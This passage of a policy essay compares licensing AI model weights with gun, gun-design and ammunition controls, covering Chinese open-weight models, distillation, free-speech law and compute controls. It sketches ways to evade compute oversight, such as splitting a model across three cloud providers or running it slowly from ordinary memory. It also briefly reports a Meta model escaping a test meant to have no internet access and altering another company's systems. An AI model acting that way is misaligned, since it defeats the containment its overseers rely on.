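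An American licence for weights would face the same problem as New York's gun laws, which is supply from places with laxer rules. Distance would not slow that supply, because a file from Beijing reaches Chicago as quickly as one from Indiana. If any country with a capable developer allows publication, its rules effectively determine what people everywhere can obtain.

At present China is the most important such country. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and released the weights soon afterwards. According to Uren, one independent index ranked K3 third among all models, open or closed, and another ranked it second, although Moonshot said K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models.

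Uren also reports a July study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. The institute compared Chinese models from mid-April with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, so it didn't include Kimi K3, which Uren thinks is probably a significant advance on the April models.

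If an American closed model gained some dangerous ability in January, a licence on its weights would keep that ability away from unlicensed holders until a foreign open-weight model caught up. On the institute's figures, that would be between May and August. A few months are worth having if the danger is hacking, because software makers can use them to find and fix flaws. They are worth less if the danger is a pathogen, since vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer. Dangerous abilities may also lag behind general ones. A joint American and British assessment rated the hacking ability of recent Chinese models as well behind, according to Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

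The United States is a lax neighbour too. MacCarthy notes that Meta plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, although an earlier version escaped a test that was meant to have no internet access and altered another company's systems. The US government could hardly ask China to stop publishing weights while American companies kept publishing theirs.

### What Washington and Beijing might do

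On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 through large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Fable model, which means training on Fable's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Dean Ball, who is now at OpenAI and does not favour open weights, doubted that distillation explains Kimi's performance, as did the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

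These threats concern theft and trade more than safety, and they would have little effect on a file already in circulation. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. According to MacCarthy, the administration also met resistance at home, where Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned for open models. He thinks this partly explains why the government's voluntary safety reviews leave out open models.

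China could cut off its supply of open-weight models far more easily than Washington could block it, since a few companies make the leading models and the government can order them to stop publishing. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models. Graham Webster, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thinks it hasn't decided. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, but also for stronger risk awareness and "controllability".

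So far Beijing has had good reasons to allow publication. Open models have won Chinese companies attention, investors and goodwill abroad, and may bring customers to China's cloud services. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve millions of users themselves. Graham Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because China already watches its internet closely and the strongest models can require millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks hacking attacks on Chinese interests might change it.

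MacCarthy proposes starting with a narrow agreement on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. He points out that the two governments already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres, and in August he saw the AI safety talks planned for September as an opening. An agreement on publishing weights would have the unusual advantage that any breach would be public, whereas a country can hide a weapons laboratory.

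The obstacles are mostly commercial. A rule against publishing strong weights would remove the cheapest competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic, so Beijing could reasonably suspect that American talk of safety was about market share. Other countries would lose as well. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud centres with specialised AI chips in only 30 countries, and argues that downloading smaller open models is one of the main ways the rest can have AI they control. Their governments would have little reason to block a site that hosted banned weights.

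MacCarthy would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling in the United States. That would give Washington leverage over a company like Moonshot if it wanted American customers for its paid services, but much less over a developer that only gave its weights away, because, as Stout notes, free weights bring in no revenue for a government to cut off.

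## What happens when the thing can be made at home or copied as a file?

A trafficker who drives pistols from Georgia to New York carries guns that a factory made and a licensed dealer first sold, so officials could require serial numbers and background checks. Someone who makes a gun at home avoids both. If he makes it from a digital design, he can copy and send the file, as people do with model weights. Laws against possessing such designs are therefore the closest thing in gun law to a possession licence for weights.

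### Guns without serial numbers

American federal law lets most people who may own a gun make one for themselves without a licence or a serial number. This used to take skill, and few people did it. In the 2010s companies began selling kits of nearly finished parts online. The kits weren't legally firearms, so the sellers didn't have to run background checks or keep records. According to The Trace (2024), buyers could finish many of these kits in under half an hour. Factory-made parts from one company, Polymer80, went into more than 88% of the identifiable home-made guns that police found at crime scenes between 2017 and 2021.

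ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* reports how many of these guns police recovered and reported to the agency each year. The total includes conversion devices, small parts that make an ordinary pistol or rifle fire like a machine gun.

| Year | All home-made guns and devices | Conversion devices | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
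| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The agency attributes part of the rise to police learning to recognise and report these guns. The total barely changed in 2023, but it fell by about 11% if conversion devices are excluded.

A federal rule that took effect on 24 August 2022 treated many gun kits as firearms. Sellers had to get a licence, put serial numbers on the parts and run background checks. Anyone who could lawfully own a gun could still buy a kit, but the kit maker Polymer80 lost most of its market and, after several lawsuits, had effectively closed by 2024. Everytown (2025) reports that police recovered 43% fewer Polymer80 guns in 2024 than in 2022. The collapse in sales suggests that avoiding the background check was much of the kits' appeal, since buyers who simply enjoyed building guns would have put up with one.

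Local counts also fell. Baltimore police recovered more than 500 home-made guns in 2022 and 309 in 2024, according to ABC News. Times of San Diego (2025) reports a drop in San Diego County from 210 in 2023 to 129 in 2024. Several states passed their own laws at about the same time and gun crime was falling nationally, so the whole decline can't be credited to the federal rule. The Trace's figures from California give some evidence that people who could no longer get kits didn't switch to ordinary guns. Recoveries of ordinary guns there have stayed about level since 2019, while recoveries of home-made guns rose steeply and then fell.

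The fall may not last. New York City police seized 293 home-made guns in 2025, down from 436 in 2022, but they had seized 199 by 10 August 2026, compared with 168 by the same date a year earlier (Kriegstein, *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*, 2026). Federal agents in Atlanta have warned of growing numbers there (95.5 WSB, *Federal agents warn of growing number of ghost guns in metro Atlanta*, 2026). Everytown found that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by nearly 1,000% in five years across 20 cities, though from a small base. This trend matters most for model weights because someone who prints a gun doesn't need a kit company.

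### The courts and the 2022 rule

The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on 26 March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers at least some kits (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025). The challengers had asked the court to stop the rule from applying to any home-made gun, and SCOTUSblog notes that the court rejected only that request. The justices left open whether the rule could lawfully cover a particular kit or unfinished part.

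In August 2026, a federal judge in Texas held that ATF's ghost gun rule violates the Second Amendment because Americans had made guns at home since colonial times (Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*). *Bruen* requires this kind of historical reasoning. The judge also found key provisions too vague to enforce (The Hayride's *Judge sides with Defense Distributed over gun 'frame or receiver' rules*, 2026). His order protects the gun-design company Defense Distributed and all current or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation (TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally*, 2026). If the order covers future members, as it appears to, people can escape those provisions by joining a gun-rights group, much as an Australian can get a gun licence by joining a club.

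The vagueness finding is also relevant to weights. A rule on weights would have to say when a modified model needs a licence, much as a rule on unfinished guns has to say when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm.

### A home-made gun in Japan

Japan's gun licensing is about as strict as any democracy's, and police there recorded one shooting death in 2021. On 8 July 2022, Tetsuya Yamagami killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe at a campaign event in Nara with a crude homemade gun. He had reportedly tried to buy a gun online first, but it never arrived.

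Tetsuya Yamagami, who killed Shinzo Abe with a homemade gun in 2022, never applied for a licence, so vetting could not have caught him. The case mostly shows how much harder licensing makes it for a determined person to get a gun, though opponents of gun control often cite it as proof that licensing fails. Yamagami spent many months making a weapon far worse than one an American could buy in an afternoon, and hardly anyone in Japan has done the same. His gun also armed only him, whereas a leaked model can be copied and used by many people.

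Japan responded by restricting information. Since July 2024 it has been an offence there, punishable by up to a year in prison, to publicly incite others to possess guns illegally, for example by posting instructions for making them. The offence doesn't cover people who only read the instructions.

### When owning a design is a crime

The fight over printable guns began in May 2013, when Cody Wilson's company Defense Distributed put the design for a plastic pistol online. People downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department told the company to take the design down because publishing it might require an export licence. The company complied, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites, as copies of the LLaMA model weights did ten years later.

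New South Wales went further in 2015 and made it a crime to possess a digital design for making a gun on a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the holder meant to make anything. Possession includes controlling a copy on somebody else's computer. A law on weights would have to address the same question, namely whether a start-up possesses the weights it keeps on machines rented from Amazon.

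Canada chose a narrower offence in December 2023. Prosecutors must prove that the person had the file for the purpose of making or trafficking a gun or a banned device.

| | New South Wales | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| What the person holds | A digital design for making a gun on a printer or milling machine | Computer data about a gun or banned device that such a machine can use |
| Intent | None required | Making or trafficking guns or banned devices |
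| Who is safe | Licensed gunmakers; people who didn't know they had it, or who received it unasked and promptly got rid of it; approved researchers | Anyone without that purpose |
| Maximum penalty | 14 years in prison | 10 years in prison |

Tasmania and South Australia have since adopted possession offences similar to the one in New South Wales. American states have mostly concentrated on distribution. In 2018, for example, New Jersey banned giving such files to people in the state who aren't licensed gunmakers.

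One of the first people convicted in New South Wales was Sicen Sun, a Sydney man who had printed imitation pistols modelled on those in a video game. Police found him after he advertised one online. Such cases usually start with a physical object or someone's boast, because police seldom have a reason to search a computer for designs alone. In practice the offence of possessing designs mainly lets prosecutors add a charge, or act when police find designs and a printer but no finished gun. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether either law reduced gun crime, and police in New South Wales still find printed guns.

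Neither law suits general-purpose AI models. Hardly anyone needs a file for printing a pistol, so a legislature can ban possession and exempt a few licensed gunmakers. But many people have lawful uses for a capable model, and a ban without an intent requirement would make them all offenders unless they had a licence. Canada's purpose test would spare them, but it would also spare a future attacker until he did something that revealed his plans. Possession licences are meant to remove the need to prove intent, but for model weights they would require many harmless people to apply.

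### Printers that refuse

Some officials would rather control 3D printers than gun files. In 2025 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, asked a Chinese printer company to install software that blocks the printing of common gun parts. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring such software in every 3D printer sold in the state, along with harsher penalties for distributing gun files, according to Kriegstein. Legislators in California and Washington State introduced similar printer bills in 2026.

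Supporters of software that stops 3D printers from making gun parts compare it with photocopiers that won't copy banknotes. FOSS Force's *Dear Mr. District Attorney, Fight 3D Printed Guns the Right Way* (2025) explains why the comparison is poor. There are only a few hundred banknote designs, the copier's maker knows exactly what each looks like, and only near-perfect copies matter. Gun parts can take many shapes, some like ordinary brackets and tubes, and people keep inventing new ones. Someone could also build a printer from published plans and leave the software out.

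This objection is convincing if the aim is to stop everyone. But blocking software might still stop a teenager who downloads a well-known design for a shop-bought printer, and small obstacles do seem to stop people like him. The software could also block many lawful prints, and the bills' supporters would need to show how often it does so.

A company that sells hosted access to an AI model has a much better chance of spotting misuse than a home 3D printer does, because the company can compare requests and change its filters overnight, while the printer handles one shape at a time.

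### A British offence for one kind of model

British law already makes it a crime to possess an indecent image of a child, even one made by computer. The Crime and Policing Bill would extend the ban to anything, including a program or data file, that somebody has made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse. Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a tool would carry up to five years in prison. The definition is broad enough to cover model weights that someone has trained further on abuse images.

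The bill provides defences for work such as investigating crime. In late 2025 the government added a scheme that would let approved AI developers and child-protection groups test whether models can produce such images, since a developer who did this without permission could break the law. After Parliament passed the bill, ministers would choose when the offence came into force.

The narrow purpose makes the offence much easier to write. Almost nobody has a lawful use for a model adapted to make these images, so the bill needs only a short list of exceptions and no licensing office. It also doesn't need to set how capable a model must be, because a court only has to decide what somebody made or adapted the model to do. The training images, the file name and the forum where people shared the model can all be evidence of that purpose, and the holder usually knows it too.

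The bill doesn't cover a general image model that could produce abuse images but that nobody adapted for the purpose. That limit protects millions of ordinary users, but a weight-licensing law with the same limit would exempt most of the models its supporters worry about. A model that can help design a pathogen can usually do so because it is good at biology, not because its maker intended it.

A legislature could still copy the British approach for weights altered to help with cyberattacks or to remove their refusals. Hacking would be the hard case, because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. When Hugging Face analysed the attack on its systems in July 2026, it needed a model that would read real attack commands without refusing. The company's purpose was lawful, but someone could have adapted an identical file for crime. The authorities would have to license such models or,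 as Canada does with gun designs, prove intent.

### Are model weights speech?

Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before somebody speaks. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint. Gun licences don't have this problem, but a ban on gun files might.

Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015 over its gun design files, arguing that the government had in effect required a licence to speak. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the government's order while the case continued, without deciding whether the files were speech. The Trump administration settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish, and a group of states sued to stop publication. Since 2021 Commerce Department rules have required an export licence before anyone posts a ready-to-print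 gun design on the open internet. The United States already licenses the publication of one kind of file, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on that requirement.

In early 2026 another appeals court rejected Defense Distributed's challenge to the New Jersey law. The judges held that computer code isn't automatically speech and that courts must look at what the particular code expresses. The ruling helps anyone defending a rule on weights, but it also means the government might have to argue separately that each kind of file isn't speech.

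Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, make the fullest argument that the First Amendment doesn't cover weights. They start with *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an academic who wanted to publish an encryption program. The appeals court treated his source code, the text that programmers write and read, as speech. Mark and Scher compare weights with object code, the version meant only for the machine, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one and engineers don't use them to express ideas to each other. They think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, because engineers write them as text and discuss them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, draws a similar line between code that people read and instructions for a machine.

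The comparison with object code is sensible, but *Bernstein* supports it less than Mark and Scher suggest. The appeals court expressed no opinion on object code, though they write that it refused to treat object code as speech. The court later withdrew its decision to rehear the case, but never reheard it. Readability is also an incomplete test, because a ban on music files would clearly restrict expression even though nobody can read those byte by byte either.

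An essay in Lawfare argues that a language model is a model of expressive activity, so it has a claim to count as speech itself and to receive the strictest protection the courts give. The government would then have to show that no less restrictive rule would achieve its aim. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot may give an opinion about the best Beatle that neither its maker nor its user shares, so it is hard to call that opinion a message from one human to another. The article still accepts that some laws on AI systems and weights could be unconstitutional.

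Mark and Scher also think licensing could survive even if weights counted as speech, provided applicants had fair procedures. They see administrative law as a bigger threat to licensing, because an agency would probably need a new statute from Congress and might then write its rules too slowly to keep up with AI. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that several Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

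Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the speech question unsettled but advises building speech protections into any licensing system. This is good advice, because a law that depended on winning that question in court could be struck down after years of work. The Supreme Court set out the usual safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. A licensing office that took a year to decide on an application for weights would fail the first requirement, and a rule that made applicants show why they need the weights would be hard to reconcile with the third.

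The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes the controls the government placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026. EFF helped establish the principle that "code is speech" in the encryption cases, and it argues that export controls are easy to abuse, especially when officials impose them without clear standards. It accepts that the risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited rules. The June order supports EFF's argument about abuse better than its argument about speech, because the order restricted the use of hosted models and nobody was trying to publish the weights.

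Most of this argument concerns publishing, and a licence to possess would raise a slightly different issue. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for having obscene films at home. In 1990 it allowed states to punish possession of child sexual abuse images, because of the harm to the children. A licence for weights would need a justification closer to the one in the 1990 case. Evidence that a model could help cause mass deaths would probably be a strong justification, but evidence that it wrote good phishing emails might not be enough.

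### Making a model instead of holding one

Someone who can't get a licence or a leaked copy could also train his own model, but training a strong one from scratch is far beyond a hobbyist. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the chip time for the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, not counting research, staff or earlier attempts.

Distillation can be far cheaper. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 teaching the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. In January 2025 researchers trained an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 worked problems with solutions from Google's Gemini. After 26 minutes of training on 16 chips, it was very good at competition mathematics.

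Both teams started with an open-weight model that already had most of the ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained this way copied ChatGPT's style but improved little on tasks their training examples didn't cover. Cheap distillation therefore resembles finishing a gun from a kit, because somebody else has done the hard part.

The American experience with gun kits suggests controlling the companies that supply the part that is hard to make, which for AI means the developers of strong open-weight models. But while no more Polymer80 kits reached the market after the company closed, people can keep using a developer's last model as a starting point indefinitely after it stops publishing.

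Companies carry out distillation at scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The US government later considered sanctions over similar accusations about Kimi K3. As Stout points out, the conduct that the government complained of involved fraudulent access and smuggled chips, not open weights. A possession licence would not have covered that conduct, since the laboratories collected Claude's answers and never held its weights.

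Hosted access is the obvious alternative for applicants who fail a need test, but it leaves a gap because every customer can learn something about how to imitate the model. The host can limit the number of questions, check identities and look for suspicious patterns of use. Refusing some questions also helps, because a copy can't be trained on answers the model never gave. But the copy may still gain general skill in chemistry or programming, and the imitator can then train it further on material from elsewhere.

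| Route | Who can do it | Rough cost | How that is changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun from a kit | Most adults | A few hundred dollars | Harder in the US since 2022 |
| 3D-printed gun | A patient hobbyist | A few hundred dollars, including the printer | Getting easier |
| Distilling onto a small open-weight model | A competent programmer | Under $1,000 | Cheaper, and the starting models keep improving |
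| Distilling a leading model at scale | A company with many accounts and a data centre | Millions of dollars | Cheaper, but hosts are watching for it |
| Training a strong model from scratch | A well-funded company or a state | Tens of millions of dollars or more, with research | Cheaper for any fixed level of ability |

The last row matters most for a licence meant to endure. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 to train in 2019, and by early 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy could train a model of about the same ability for under $100. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, though the figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. If a model costs $100 million to train today and the trend continues, the cost of matching it falls as follows, even if chips get no cheaper.

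| Years from now | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.5 million | $30 million |
| 4 | $1.6 million | $9 million |
| 6 | $200,000 | $2.8 million |

In six years, a university department could afford to match today's model on the faster estimate, and a medium-sized company could on the slower one. Licensing today's weights would still delay them, but an authority that kept licensing models of the same ability would face more potential makers every year.

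## Is it easier to license what a gun or a model needs in order to work?

If officials can't keep track of printed pistols or leaked models, they could try to license the cartridges and computers needed to use them.

### Bullets instead of guns

Guns last for decades, so a ban on new sales leaves the old ones in working order, but a cartridge fires only once. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote in *Pasadena Adopts Ammunition Control*, a 1995 statement to the Senate, that he had argued for ammunition control for more than ten years because "Guns don't kill people, bullets do". Congress didn't pass his bill, which, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), would have put a 10,000% tax on two especially destructive types of bullet, or $100 on a $1 cartridge. The bill would also have charged makers and importers of handgun ammunition $10,000 a year unless they sold only to the police and other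 government agencies.

Restricting ammunition works only if existing stocks run down reasonably fast. Washington Monthly (1994) mentioned a claim that the country had a four-year supply, and added that nobody knew whether it was true. Cartridges kept dry still fire after decades, and many hobbyists reload spent cases at home. Most killings also take only a handful of rounds, while a target shooter can fire 200 in an afternoon, so a tax high enough to stop a murderer would end target shooting first.

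The United States had already tried requiring dealers to record who bought ammunition, under the Gun Control Act of 1968. Congress dropped the requirement for the most common small-calibre cartridges in 1982 and for nearly all the rest in 1986, with the support of ATF, which had found the records of little use to the police. A cartridge has no serial number, so a detective with a spent case from a crime scene can't tell which of thousands of sales it came from.

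Records can still show who is buying. A Los Angeles law required dealers to log ammunition sales, and in 2004 researchers compared two months of those logs with criminal records. Fewer than 3% of the buyers were barred from having ammunition, but together this group had bought about 10,000 rounds. They had given dealers their real names, which suggests that a check at the counter would have stopped at least some of them.

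Britain and Australia make ammunition part of the gun licence. A British rifle owner's certificate states how many rounds of each calibre he may hold, and the seller records each sale on it. Australian shops may sell customers ammunition only for the types of gun they are licensed to own. These rules apply to lawful gun owners and add little to the licence. They may explain why the British prisoners interviewed in 2006 found ammunition harder to get than guns, though nobody has separated their effect from that of the gun laws.

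### A check for every box

California went further than any other state. In 2016 its voters approved background checks for ammunition buyers, and since July 2019 buyers have had to pass one for each purchase, in person, through a licensed seller. The usual check compares the buyer's details with the state's records of gun owners. Someone who has moved, or whose gun was never on record, can fail it even though they are legally allowed to own guns.

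In the first half of 2023 the state rejected about 58,000 of 538,000 checks, or 11%, according to figures in a federal judge's ruling of January 2024. It identified only about 140 buyers as barred, so there were more than 400 rejections for each one. Some of the people rejected corrected their records and bought ammunition later. The count leaves out barred people who didn't try to buy because of the check, and they may outnumber those it caught. Even so, any licence that depends on accurate official records risks rejecting eligible applicants, and companies change their names and addresses at least as often as gun owners do.

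The courts may strike down California's ammunition background check law. Kim Rhode, an Olympic medalist in shooting, challenged it together with the state's rifle association. The judge blocked the checks in 2024, but an appeals panel allowed them to continue during the appeal (JURIST, *US appeals court overrules decision blocking California ammunition background check law*, 2024). In July 2025 three appeal judges ruled 2–1 that the checks violate the Second Amendment (ABA Journal, *Second Amendment*). The dissenting judge thought the checks were too small a burden to violate it, since most cost a dollar and took less than a minute (Particle News).

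The appeals court then agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and cancelled the July ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Full 9th Cir. to Rehear California Ammo Background Check Suit* (2025). Eleven judges heard *Rhode v. Bonta* on 25 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *California’s Ammo Background Check Law Divides Appeals Court* (2026) reports that they disagreed over *Bruen*'s footnote on licences with objective conditions. The checks were still in force at the time, according to Josh C's *9th Circuit Panel Hears Arguments on California Ammo Background Checks*, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

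Almost nothing is known about whether any of this saves lives. Washington Monthly found little if any research on bullet control in 1994, and no published study appears to have estimated the effect of California's checks on deaths. Such a study would be hard to do because the checks began less than a year before the pandemic, when gun killings rose sharply across the country.

### The file and the computer

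Compute, meaning the chips and memory needed to train or run a model, is easier to control than ammunition in several ways. Hobbyists can load cartridges in a garage but can't make advanced chips there. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips. Most of these chips go to a fairly small number of cloud companies, AI laboratories and governments, and the sellers know who they are.

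In another way, compute is harder to control than ammunition, because running a model doesn't use up the chip. If a government stopped all sales of both, the stock of ammunition would shrink with every shot, but chips already installed would keep working for years. Their owners could also run better models on them each year, as developers learned to fit more ability into less memory. Controls on hardware should therefore become less effective over time, while controls on ammunition should become more effective.

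A model with one trillion weights, the size of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, takes up 500 gigabytes when each weight is stored at four bits, or half a byte. A connection of one gigabit per second can download it in about 67 minutes. Running the model at a normal speed then requires 500 gigabytes of fast memory. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes, so it takes seven of them just to hold the weights. An ordinary server with eight leaves some room for the model's working data.

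GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, charges $2 an hour for an H100 and puts the hardware cost of running Kimi K2.6 at eight times that. Someone with the weights can therefore run one of the best open-weight models of spring 2026 for $16 an hour.

The strongest open-weight model at the end of the year, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is much bigger. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At four bits each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot made it by further training Kimi K3, which is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026). The table uses the 1.56-terabyte figure and GMI Cloud's price. The last row is a model with 30 billion weights, small enough for a good gaming computer.

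| Model | Size of the file | Download at 1 gigabit per second | Chips needed | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 8 H100s (one server) | $16 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, for a few users | 1.56 TB | 3½ hours | 24 H100s (three servers) | $48 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, for a business with many users | 1.56 TB | 3½ hours | 64 or more | $128 or more |
| A model with 30 billion weights | 15 GB | 2 minutes | One gaming card | None, if the user owns the card |

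Moonshot recommends 64 chips for serving K3 to many users, according to Yotta Labs, which itself sells computing. Newer chips have more memory, so a user needs fewer of them but pays more for each. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as suitable, and eight of those chips can hold the whole file.

H100s sold for roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each when they were new, so 24 of them would have cost at least $600,000, not counting servers and electricity. Renting 24 for a week costs about $8,000, which a ransom gang like Scattered Spider can afford but a teenager with a grudge can't.

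### Running a large model slowly

These figures assume that the user wants answers quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each word or piece of a word it produces. At four bits each, those take up 52 gigabytes. If the user can accept slower answers, a computer can keep all the weights in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper, or even on a drive, and fetch the ones it needs each time.

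A server that reads a model's weights from ordinary memory at 400 gigabytes per second can produce at most about eight tokens (pieces of words) per second, so a 5,000-token answer takes about 11 minutes. If the server reads them from a fast drive at ten gigabytes per second, the same answer takes about seven hours. No company would serve customers at these speeds, but someone with a few dozen questions about a pathogen could leave the machine running overnight.

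Licensing compute has the same weakness as licensing ammunition. People who fire thousands of rounds are usually sportsmen, and people who need racks of fast chips are usually running businesses. A criminal who wants to attack thousands of companies at once also needs fast chips, so hardware controls could slow him down. They would do much less against one patient person planning an epidemic.

### Controls on chips

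The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The 2023 version of the restrictions was strict enough to stop sales of the RTX 4090, a gaming card, in China. Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries and use them over the internet. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). BIS had said for years that remote use of software is not an export, and tying the licence to the chips may avoid that problem.

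Even before the rule took effect, TechNode carried a report that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to Tencent under American pressure. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill, would also require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location.

Export rules mostly affect who can train the next strong model. If they work, Moonshot and its competitors will have less computing power and may publish weaker models or publish later, which would help a licensing authority in any country. But the rules don't restrict an American who rents three servers in Ohio to run a model Moonshot has already published, or a Chinese company that runs it on Chinese chips. TechNode reports that Huawei has adapted its own AI systems to run Kimi K3.1 Pro.

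### Asking cloud companies who their customers are

A licence for weights could rely on the cloud companies instead. A company would have to identify the customer and see a licence before renting out enough chips to run a licensed model, much as a British shop checks a certificate before selling cartridges. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed something similar, a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. The rule wouldn't have covered Americans, or anyone who only ran a model somebody else had trained.

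The first difficulty for a broader rule is where to set the threshold. Kimi K2.6 fits on one server with eight chips, but a threshold that low would cover a large part of the cloud industry, because many ordinary businesses rent such servers. A higher threshold, such as 20 chips, would catch someone who rented enough chips for Kimi K3.1 Pro in one place.

He could get round that by splitting the model between accounts. A language model works through its layers in order, and Kimi K3 has 93, so three servers could hold 31 each. An ordinary internet connection could easily carry the data that passes between them. K3 represents each piece of text between layers as 7,168 numbers, which is about 14 kilobytes at two bytes per number, or some multiple of that because its later layers also use the results of earlier ones. The delay between data centres would slow the answers, but he could rent one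 server from each of three companies, and none of them would see anything unusual. To catch him, the companies would have to share customer records with each other or with the government.

Criminals could also get around identity checks by using a stolen identity or a shell company. Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, and money launderers still open accounts, but banks catch some of them, and the requirement gives investigators a name to start from. A check would cost a cloud company little compared with a customer's bill of several thousand dollars, so checking identities there is more practical than checking everyone who downloads a model for free.

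Privacy is a harder problem. A cloud company can count the chips and hours a customer uses without looking at what the customer does with them. To learn which model the customer is running, it would have to inspect the machines' memory, which may also hold a hospital's patient records or a law firm's documents. The encrypting chips that RAND recommends to protect weights from theft would also block this inspection, so a government would have to choose between preventing theft and detecting unlicensed models. It could ask customers to declare which model they run and punish false declarations, but that would depend on their honesty, as do signed statements that a file has been deleted.

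Foreign cloud providers limit what licensing computing power can achieve. An American rule binds American companies wherever their data centres are, and Washington can put pressure on foreign companies that buy American chips. It has little hold over a Chinese company that rents out Huawei chips. An American customer of such a company would still have to go to some trouble, leave a payment record and trust a stranger's computer with his plans.

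### How long the hardware barrier lasts

An AI ability reaches the public in stages. At first, only the developer's customers can use it, and the developer can monitor them. Then someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model that needs data-centre chips to run. Later, developers fit the same ability into a model that runs on a home computer, and cloud companies and chip sellers can no longer check who uses it.

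The first delay is now short. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI, a research group, measures an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

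The best figures for home computers are older, with data that stop in August 2025. Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, priced under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from six to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, Alibaba published a model with about 30 billion weights that scored 53 on a widely used index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 when it was released less than eight months earlier.

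Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real delay may be longer. A small model can also store fewer facts, which probably matters more for biology than for hacking, although it can look them up. The leading open-weight models have grown too. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory holds at most 64 billion weights at four bits, so a developer would have to fit the ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro into about a 44th of its size.

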